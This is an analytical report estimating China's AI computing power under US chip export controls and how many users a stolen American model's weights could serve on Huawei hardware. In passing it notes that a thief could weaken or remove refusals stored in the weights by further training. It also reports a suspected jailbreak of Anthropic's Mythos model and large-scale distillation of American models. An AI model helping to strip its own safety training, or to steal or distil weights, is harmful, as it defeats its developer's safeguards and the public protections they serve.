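# What Chinese AI developers could do with stolen American model weights under chip export controls

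## What would a thief have, and what do US export controls restrict?

A finished AI model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the model writes in reply to any input. RAND, an American research institute, says they encode the model's core capabilities. A thief who copied the file would have the model. American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell only the outputs, through apps and an API (a paid interface that lets outside programs send queries to the model).

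A Chinese company or state agency that stole the weights would still need computers to run them. Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's supply of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. How useful a stolen file is to a Chinese holder therefore depends on what it contains, how much computing power each use takes, and how many chips the holder can get.

### The file

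A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with worked examples, feedback and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Running the finished model is called inference, during which the weights stay fixed and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

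American developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but suppose one has 3 trillion parameters. If each is stored in 8 bits, or one byte, the file is about 3 terabytes and fits on one ordinary external hard drive. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes 6 terabytes. At 4 bits, it takes 1.5 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

Running the model is harder than storing it. The chips must hold the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so a 3-terabyte model needs 22 H200s just to hold its weights. The processor must also fetch weights from HBM at every step of generating text, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating.

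Most large models now reduce the data read per token with a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into many parts, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Our 3-trillion-parameter model might use 100 billion active parameters for any one token, so the chips would read about 100 gigabytes per token instead of 3 terabytes. The whole file still has to sit in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Operators also group many users' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them, which makes a copy that serves thousands of people at once far cheaper per token than a copy that serves one.

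Unlike inference, training depends most on arithmetic speed and the links between chips, because a large run spreads over thousands of chips that calculate continuously and exchange results after every step. This difference explains much of the history of the export controls.

Little else of value would come with the weights. A thief could infer much of the model's design from the shapes of the number tables. The thief would probably also find the small configuration file and the tokenizer, the table that converts text into tokens, since developers tend to store these near the weights. The thief would not get the training data, the training code, or the record of which experiments failed. The software that serves the model to customers is also separate, and engineers tune it to particular chips. A Chinese holder with Huawei processors would have to port the model, making it run correctly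 and efficiently on hardware it was not built for.

A thief would get only some of a model's safety measures. Post-training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and those refusals are stored in the weights, where further training can weaken or remove them. The programs that screen questions and answers, and the staff who watch for suspicious accounts, would remain with the developer. The thief would also lack the know-how of the people who built the model. That know-how may matter most over time, because its makers will go on to build the next model and the stolen file won't include their later improvements.

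### The chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has rewritten the chip rules several times.

*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) traces the first AI-specific controls, issued in October 2022, to scaling laws, the observation that larger training runs yield more capable models. If that held, a country without advanced chips would fall behind. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted both the chips and the tools for making them. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the chip limits were based on arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, and they barred Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as its standard chips but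 slower links. Slow links hamper a training run across thousands of chips but matter much less for inference, so in its first year the rule mainly restricted training, and only imperfectly.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect on 17 November. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule set new thresholds for deciding which chips need a licence and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The new limits on arithmetic performance were far stricter, so they affected both training and inference, but the rule did not limit memory speed.

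**The H20, until April 2025.** Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around that omission. It had unusually fast memory but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. Researchers commonly count computing power in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as about 0.15. ChinaTalk nonetheless judges it arguably better than an H100 for inference (serving a model to users). Nvidia sold the H20 in China until April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales, a decision that mostly affected inference.

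A separate US export control covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it affects Chinese chipmakers as well as Chinese buyers. AI Frontiers reported that most of the HBM in Huawei's AI processors in mid-2025 had been bought or smuggled from abroad. An HBM shortage limits both training and inference, but it limits inference more.

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a strong chip for both purposes. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the rule replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on conditions that include adequate supply in the United States, testing by an American third party and safeguards against remote use by others.

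In July, senior Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that chip exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. US licenses allowed each firm up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

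By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which wanted to reduce reliance on American technology. In early November, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

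The count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong may be too high. Kress put licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, though Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stock as sold. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have presumably already cleared US export controls. If the count is roughly right, a decision in Beijing could release hundreds of thousands of them.

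**19 November 2026.** BIS (2026) announced the newest rule, which is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls on physical chip shipments. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in overseas data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, where operators could buy chips that Chinese buyers could not. As recently as May, BIS (2026) had told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing operations.

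According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add up the computing power of data centres that they have linked to work as one. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil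 and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. It formally repeals a January 2025 control on exporting model weights themselves, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

This rule affects both training and inference. Long-distance communication delays seem to be less of an obstacle to Chinese firms using overseas chips for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggested. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, which they have if they are in the same building, however far away the engineers are. Using overseas chips has a different drawback for a thief, who would have to load the stolen weights onto machines that someone else operates, often within reach of American law.

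Overall, the controls appear to have hindered Chinese developers in running models more than in creating them. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. It noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had to restrict access to its API after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. But media reports also suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, so the evidence for a shortage was mixed.

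### The public record on theft

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading American model's weights. A theft could still have happened, because a skilled intruder might leave no trace and a company that discovered the theft might not disclose it.

The record does contain a good deal of unauthorised or hostile *use* of AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group, cites analyses by AI companies indicating that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the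 targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms allegedly sent the models huge numbers of queries and kept the answers, which requires an account but not a copy of the weights.

The closest incident to a reported theft involved Mythos, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026 for only a small group of companies because it was good at finding security flaws in software. In June the company publicly released Fable 5, a version with guardrails against such uses. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 13 June Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order stemmed partly from a suspicion that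 a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

This story came from one unnamed person. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House had learned of it. Fortune (2026) reported a suspicion that the group had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails, that Amazon had discovered. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, publicly gave the jailbreak as the only reason for the order. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described cases that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That counts somewhat against the story, though the report covered only the most notable cases that Anthropic had caught.

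Even if the suspicion was right, it concerned access to a model, not possession of its weights. Someone with access sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can log the questions, filter the answers and close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, alter it and keep it permanently, but must supply all the computing power. Chip controls therefore restrict that person much more than an account holder, on whom they have little effect.

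There are five things such a person might do with it:

- Offer the model to millions of users, as its American developer does, which takes the most inference hardware.
- Run a few copies for a small number of valuable tasks, such as finding flaws in an adversary's software.
- Use the model as a teacher, generating material on which to train a Chinese model.
- Study the weights for clues to how the developer made them, or adapt the model with further training.
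- Put the model to work on AI research, so that the next Chinese model arrives sooner.

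## How much computing power do Chinese developers have?

At the end of 2025 China probably had AI chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s (2 million H100-equivalents, or H100e), roughly a tenth of the world's total. Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100e in foreign data centres. No government or company publishes a reliable count of either, so researchers estimate the totals from company accounts, customs records, court cases and press reports. Their estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things.

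### Counting the chips

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest source, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI used customs records to trace chips from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged (joined to their memory). *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the October release, adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips.

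Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published six months earlier, put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, half the later figure. Google held about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total. The count was based on ownership and covered only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It left out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

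ChinaTalk tried to include all of these and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where the computing power comes from | Median (H100e) | 90% range | How ChinaTalk estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales of Nvidia and AMD chips, mostly from Epoch AI's data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | A simulation built on reported cases and an earlier think-tank estimate |
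| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Shipments by Huawei (about 700,000 H100e) and smaller Chinese firms |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known overseas data centres, scaled up for those nobody has reported |

In a second calculation for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing power that China's models need for training and for serving users. He reached nearly the same total without seeing the first estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates have wide margins of error, and ChinaTalk considers its number accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The total also doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out.

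The 5%, 10% and 14% figures differ largely because they count different chips. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million H100e. The world's stock was about 20 million, so that is just under 6%, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese chipmakers brings the total to about 1.8 million, or 9%, close to Epoch AI's October figure for chips located in China. The last million in ChinaTalk's estimate, which raises the share to 14%, is in other countries.

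A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article, put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an H100 manages about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech used 16-bit figures, as Chinese statistics usually do, the total is about 1.6 million H100e. That is in the same range as other estimates, but it is only a rough check because the government may not have counted smuggled chips and local authorities have reasons to inflate their numbers.

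### Smuggled and rented chips

The weakest parts of these totals are the chips that smugglers brought in and the chips that Chinese companies rent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first, based on exports, starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI discounted the cases for false allegations and for chips that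 never reached China, then scaled them up using its guess of what fraction of all smuggling becomes public (10% to 80%, with a median of 25%). This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the quantity each one sells, relying on reporters who had questioned dozens of them. The median was about 700,000, and averaging the two simulations gave 660,000. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is not independent of Epoch AI's, because it rests partly on the same evidence, including a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

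The guess about the detection rate matters more than any other input, since a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on this guess. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 200,000 H100e. Since this covers only one route, the bottom of Epoch AI's range looks too low, although some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

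The ChinaTechNews commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the same prices, that is 560,000 to 650,000 H100e, though an opinion piece is weak evidence for such a figure. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts in China. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

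Rented computing power is even harder to measure, because cloud companies do not say how much they sell to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that American cloud companies own, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of the remainder. ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million is near the bottom of that range. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a data-centre project in Johor, Malaysia, in which the American cloud company Oracle supplies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

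Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on overseas computing power, which the November 2026 rule on remote access threatens to cut off. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Moonshot has an interest in how regulators and investors see the rule, so its forecast could be too long or too short. Still, it would have little reason to expect such a delay if it could easily switch to chips in China.

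A developer that had stolen model weights would have good reason to avoid rented machines, which would leave it with the chips inside China. Those chips provide the computing power of about 1.8 to 2 million Nvidia H100s, roughly half of it from foreign chips and half from Chinese-made ones.

### Why the total depends on the task

An H100e measures arithmetic speed, so it is a better guide to training than to inference. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory speed is usually the limit. Huawei has designed a version of its current chip for each stage. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, for decode, has the same processor but reads memory at 4 terabytes per second.

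Nvidia's B300, a much stronger chip than any Washington lets Chinese companies buy, reads memory at 8 terabytes per second, only twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT. It does arithmetic about five times as fast when both chips use the same number format. A Chinese company using Huawei chips is therefore at a far smaller disadvantage in generating answers than in training.

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested this claim by modelling how quickly each chip could serve large Chinese models. He found that one B300 does the inference work of three to five Ascends, which is consistent with Liang's ratio. For training the most capable models, he estimated that one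 B300 does the work of eight to ten.

The training ratio is worse than the arithmetic alone would suggest because a training run keeps thousands of chips synchronized, so when one chip fails or a link slows down, the others wait. Huawei reported that a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends used 30% of their theoretical speed, and Cunningham allows for further losses from failures and restarts. By his ratios, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would do the work of 3,200 to 5,300 B300s in inference but only 1,600 to 2,000 in training. These ratios come from a model of the hardware, checked against a few public tests, and assume software written for Huawei's chips, which a stolen American model would not initially have.

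Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the think-tank estimate of smuggling, also got different totals for training and inference when he forecast how much computing power China would acquire in 2026. He forecast about 320,000 B300-equivalents for training, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000, and about 670,000 for inference from the same chips. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of the training figure and Huawei Ascends about 25%, and both are much closer to a B300 in memory speed than in arithmetic.

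The H200 part of that forecast has fallen short so far because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports by November, according to Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026). Without the H200s, Grunewald's training figure would fall to about 130,000 B300-equivalents. If Beijing released the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China's domestic stock would grow by about 600,000 H100e, or nearly a third.

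The older chips already in China also compare better with H100s when used for inference. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, an export chip with fast memory but slow arithmetic, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100e. If each H20 serves a model about as well as an H100, which ChinaTalk considers plausible, the H20s would equal 1.5 million H100s for inference, and China's domestic total would be over 3 million H100e instead of 1.8 million. Counting Huawei's chips by memory speed would raise the total further.

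However, the newest American systems are improving fastest at the kind of inference that matters most for AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's new index of agent capacity also counts communication between chips, which Nvidia's latest racks do well. American companies receive most of these systems, so China's share of inference capacity may be falling even though its chips are comparatively good at inference.

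### What Huawei can add

Huawei designs the chips that provide most of China's domestic AI computing power. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI expected Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would make about 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's margins of error, it would produce no more than 6% as much.

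The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Huawei has been using since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower ordinary memory. The remaining half a million or so depend on stockpiled foreign HBM and smuggled stacks.

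If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Its share would be about 3% if measured by memory speed. Epoch AI also modeled an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it, costing more than $40 billion. Huawei's 2028 output would then be about 11% of Nvidia's. By 2030, an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would allow Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100e a year.

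The software is behind too. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese engineers have since made progress. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat scores well below the leading models in independent tests.

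The absolute amount of computing power in China is a better guide to what developers there could do with a stolen model than China's share of world output, because running the model takes a certain number of chips regardless of how many Google or Microsoft has. That amount is growing quickly. In 2026 alone, Huawei is adding nearly as much computing power as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. China's share matters more for the race to train the next model, and there the rest of the world is extending its lead. Broadcom, which builds Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than double what Huawei will make all year.

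### What one company can use

No Chinese developer can draw on the whole national stock of chips. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and smaller firms own separate parts of it, and most of their chips are serving customers. The chips also come from about a dozen makers, whose products use different software and links between chips. Cunningham notes that companies cannot simply combine chips from different makers into one tightly coordinated training cluster. These chips can still run separate copies of a model if someone ports it to each kind.

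Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* often relies on electricity capacity and spending. The few figures available for China are modest. DeepSeek has 16,000 Huawei chips and an unknown number from Nvidia. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. But Grunewald thought the largest cluster Oracle was building abroad for ByteDance might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, nearly as much as he expected all of China to acquire at home that year.

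The best-known claim that China already has enough comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He said in April 2026 that the computing power needed to train a model in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos was abundant in China. His claim supports the case for looser controls, from which Nvidia would profit, but it can be tested against the estimates.

Anthropic has not said how much computing it used to train Mythos. Suppose the final training run needed 10^27 operations, ten times the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a run. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If the chips achieve 30% of that speed, 200,000 H100e, about a tenth of the chips in China, would finish in a little over three months. Grunewald similarly estimated that a single year's acquisitions could train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at the same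 time.

So Huang is right that China has enough chips for one such run, but "abundant" goes too far. According to Cunningham, the final run often uses a fifth or less of the computing that a new model requires, and the rest goes to failed designs, smaller test models and post-training. On that basis, a Mythos-class programme would need at least 500 days on the same 200,000 H100e. There is also no public evidence that any Chinese company has that many suitable chips linked together on the mainland. ByteDance might manage it at its overseas cluster, if the new American rule still allows it access.

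Training takes longer on Huawei chips. Cunningham estimated the computation needed to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Assuming as much training text as LongCat used, the final run would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 of Nvidia's B300s could in theory finish in five. The whole development programme would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year, or between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A run of 10^27 operations would be about forty times as large as Kimi K3's and would take the same 50,000 Ascends more than five years.

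## How many people could a stolen model serve on Chinese hardware?

DeepSeek has roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which could probably serve a stolen American model to 50 to 80 million people who only chatted with it. The same chips would support only about 100,000 people using the model as an agent, a program that works through long tasks such as writing software, or perhaps half a million with careful engineering. These estimates depend on guesses about the model's size and on how well engineers could adapt it to Huawei's chips. The Chinese government could serve many more people by pooling several companies' chips, but it would have to take those chips away from Chinese models already in use.

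### Loading the model

According to Cunningham, the chips in Huawei's Ascend 950 series have 112 to 144 gigabytes of memory each. A 3-terabyte model could therefore fit on 21 to 27 of them, which every serious Chinese developer has, though users' conversations would need additional memory.

Storing the weights at 4 bits would roughly halve the number of chips needed to hold them. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model it released in July 2026. The published file is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would fit on 11 to 14 Ascends. Moonshot ran the last stages of training with 4-bit weights so that the model learned to work at low precision. A thief who compressed an American model to 4 bits after training might lose more quality, unless its developer had trained it the same way.

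Serving the model efficiently takes more chips than fitting it in memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 linked chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, a chip that holds many experts has to read many sets of weights, each for only a few tokens. If the experts are spread over more chips, each chip reads fewer sets and uses each set for more tokens. The tokens have to travel between chips, which requires fast links. Huawei sells systems that link 384 Ascends, and 16,000 chips would fill about 42 of them.

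### Porting it to Huawei's chips

The best evidence on how long porting takes comes from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model released in April 2026. Engineers adapted it to several makers' chips and measured the results.

*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that V4 Pro ran well on Nvidia chips from the first day. Huawei also had working software on the first day, but DeepSeek had designed the model partly around Huawei's chips. Huawei's engineers would have no such help with a stolen American model.

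AMD's chips are probably a better guide. V4 Pro ran on them on the first day, but gave each user only one or two tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) reports that each chip's output rose from 20 tokens a second at first to 2,256 by 26 days after the model's release. AMD's engineers achieved this by replacing slow general-purpose code, piece by piece, with code written for their chips.

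A port can also fail without anyone noticing. One of Nvidia's own programs for running models was written as if an internal dimension were always 4,096, but V4 Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that caught the mismatch, and the program then produced corrupted text for more than a week. A thief could catch such a mistake by buying an ordinary account with the American developer and comparing its model's answers with those of the ported copy.

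Secrecy would slow the work, because the thief couldn't publish code and work with a large open-source community as AMD's engineers did. AI tools would speed it up. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising low-level chip code. A reasonable guess is that a competent team would need a few weeks to a few months. The thief could also avoid most of this work by using Nvidia chips, since foreign chips provide about half of the computing power in China.

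### Storing conversations

To write each new token, a model uses all the earlier tokens in the conversation. Recomputing the intermediate results for those tokens each time would be very slow, so the chips keep them in fast memory, next to the weights. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation, and every user needs a separate one.

The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. K3 needs 22.9 gibibytes (about 25 gigabytes) for a conversation of a million tokens, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That is about a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B, an older and much smaller model from Meta, would need. If our 3-terabyte stolen model ran on 64 of Huawei's 144-gigabyte chips, about 6 terabytes of memory would be left for the cache. That would be enough for about 250 conversations of a million tokens each if the model's cache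 were as compact as K3's, but only about 20 if it were as large as Llama's.

Nobody outside the American companies knows how compact their models' caches are. The companies pay for memory too, so they have probably compressed the caches, but perhaps less than DeepSeek, since they don't face China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek made an unusually large cut, shrinking V4's cache about 50-fold for million-token conversations. A thief couldn't easily make the same change to a stolen model, because the model is trained to use a particular cache format. The thief could instead move the caches of idle conversations to slower memory or limit how long conversations can get.

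### How many tokens a day

Cunningham estimated that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro. Allowing for downtime and uneven demand, he considered 3.1 to 4.8 trillion more realistic. These totals include input tokens, which are the prompts, documents and conversation history the model reads.

V4 Pro uses about 49 billion active parameters per token, according to besthub.dev's *DeepSeek V4 & Huawei Ascend 950PR*, a developer site and not a strong source. A leading American model may well use several times as many. To scale Cunningham's estimate, I take one stolen model with 100 billion active parameters, close to K3's 104 billion, and a heavier one with 250 billion, and assume the following:

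- Throughput falls in proportion to active parameters. Cunningham's estimates come close to this rule. V4 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model with 13 billion active parameters, has about a quarter as many as V4 Pro and processes about 3.5 times as many tokens.
- The port is as well tuned as DeepSeek's own software.
- The model's KV cache is about as compact as V4's.
- Users accept the same speed of reply.

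| Model | Active parameters | Tokens a day on 16,000 Ascends | Ascends needed for 500 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 11–17 trillion | 0.5–0.7 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 3.1–4.8 trillion | 1.7–2.6 million |
| Stolen model, lighter | 100 billion | 1.5–2.4 trillion | 3.4–5.3 million |
| Stolen model, heavier | 250 billion | 0.6–0.9 trillion | 8.5–13 million |

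The assumptions about the port and the cache favour the thief, so the real figures for a stolen model would probably be lower.

The last column uses 500 trillion because China consumed about that many tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. The figure comes from a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). DeepSeek's 16,000 chips running the lighter stolen model would supply less than 0.5% of that daily total. Serving all of China's usage with that model would take 3.4 to 5.3 million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.5 million in 2026. Most of the 500 trillion tokens must therefore come from models much smaller than a leading American one, or from input the chips had already processed and stored.

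The number of people these tokens could serve depends on how they use the model. Suppose each user sends ten chat messages a day, and the model processes 3,000 tokens per message, including the earlier conversation. At 30,000 tokens per user per day, 16,000 chips could serve 50 to 80 million such users with the lighter stolen model, or 20 to 30 million with the heavier one. A model that reasons at length before answering could use 30,000 tokens on a single question, which would cut these numbers sharply.

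Agents use far more tokens. A complex programming task can take hundreds of steps and millions of tokens, according to *KIMI之殇* (01Founder, 2026). If each person used 20 million tokens a day, or five tasks of 4 million each, the lighter model could serve only 75,000 to 120,000 people. But much of an agent's input is text it has already read, and the KV cache means the chips don't have to process it again. Moonshot reports that over 90% of the input in coding work comes from its cache, and it charges a tenth of the usual price for that input. If the price reflects the computation required, caching would cut the computation for input by about four-fifths and raise the number of heavy users to about half a million.

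A chip can process more tokens in total by handling more users at once, but each user then waits longer. A thief with few chips could therefore serve more people by offering a slower service. Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026, while leading foreign models averaged 113, according to the institute's report.

### Replacing weaker models

Chinese companies could run a stolen model without finding new chips by switching off a weaker model and using the same chips. China would gain the difference in quality between the two models, but the stolen model would need more computing power for each token.

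For an operator running V4 Pro, switching to the lighter stolen model would halve the number of tokens its chips produce, and switching to the heavier one would cut it by four-fifths. Switching from V4 Flash to the lighter model would cut it by about 85%. Switching would be worthwhile for work on which the V4 model often fails, such as a difficult programming task that would otherwise need several attempts, but would make little sense for simple work such as translating a menu.

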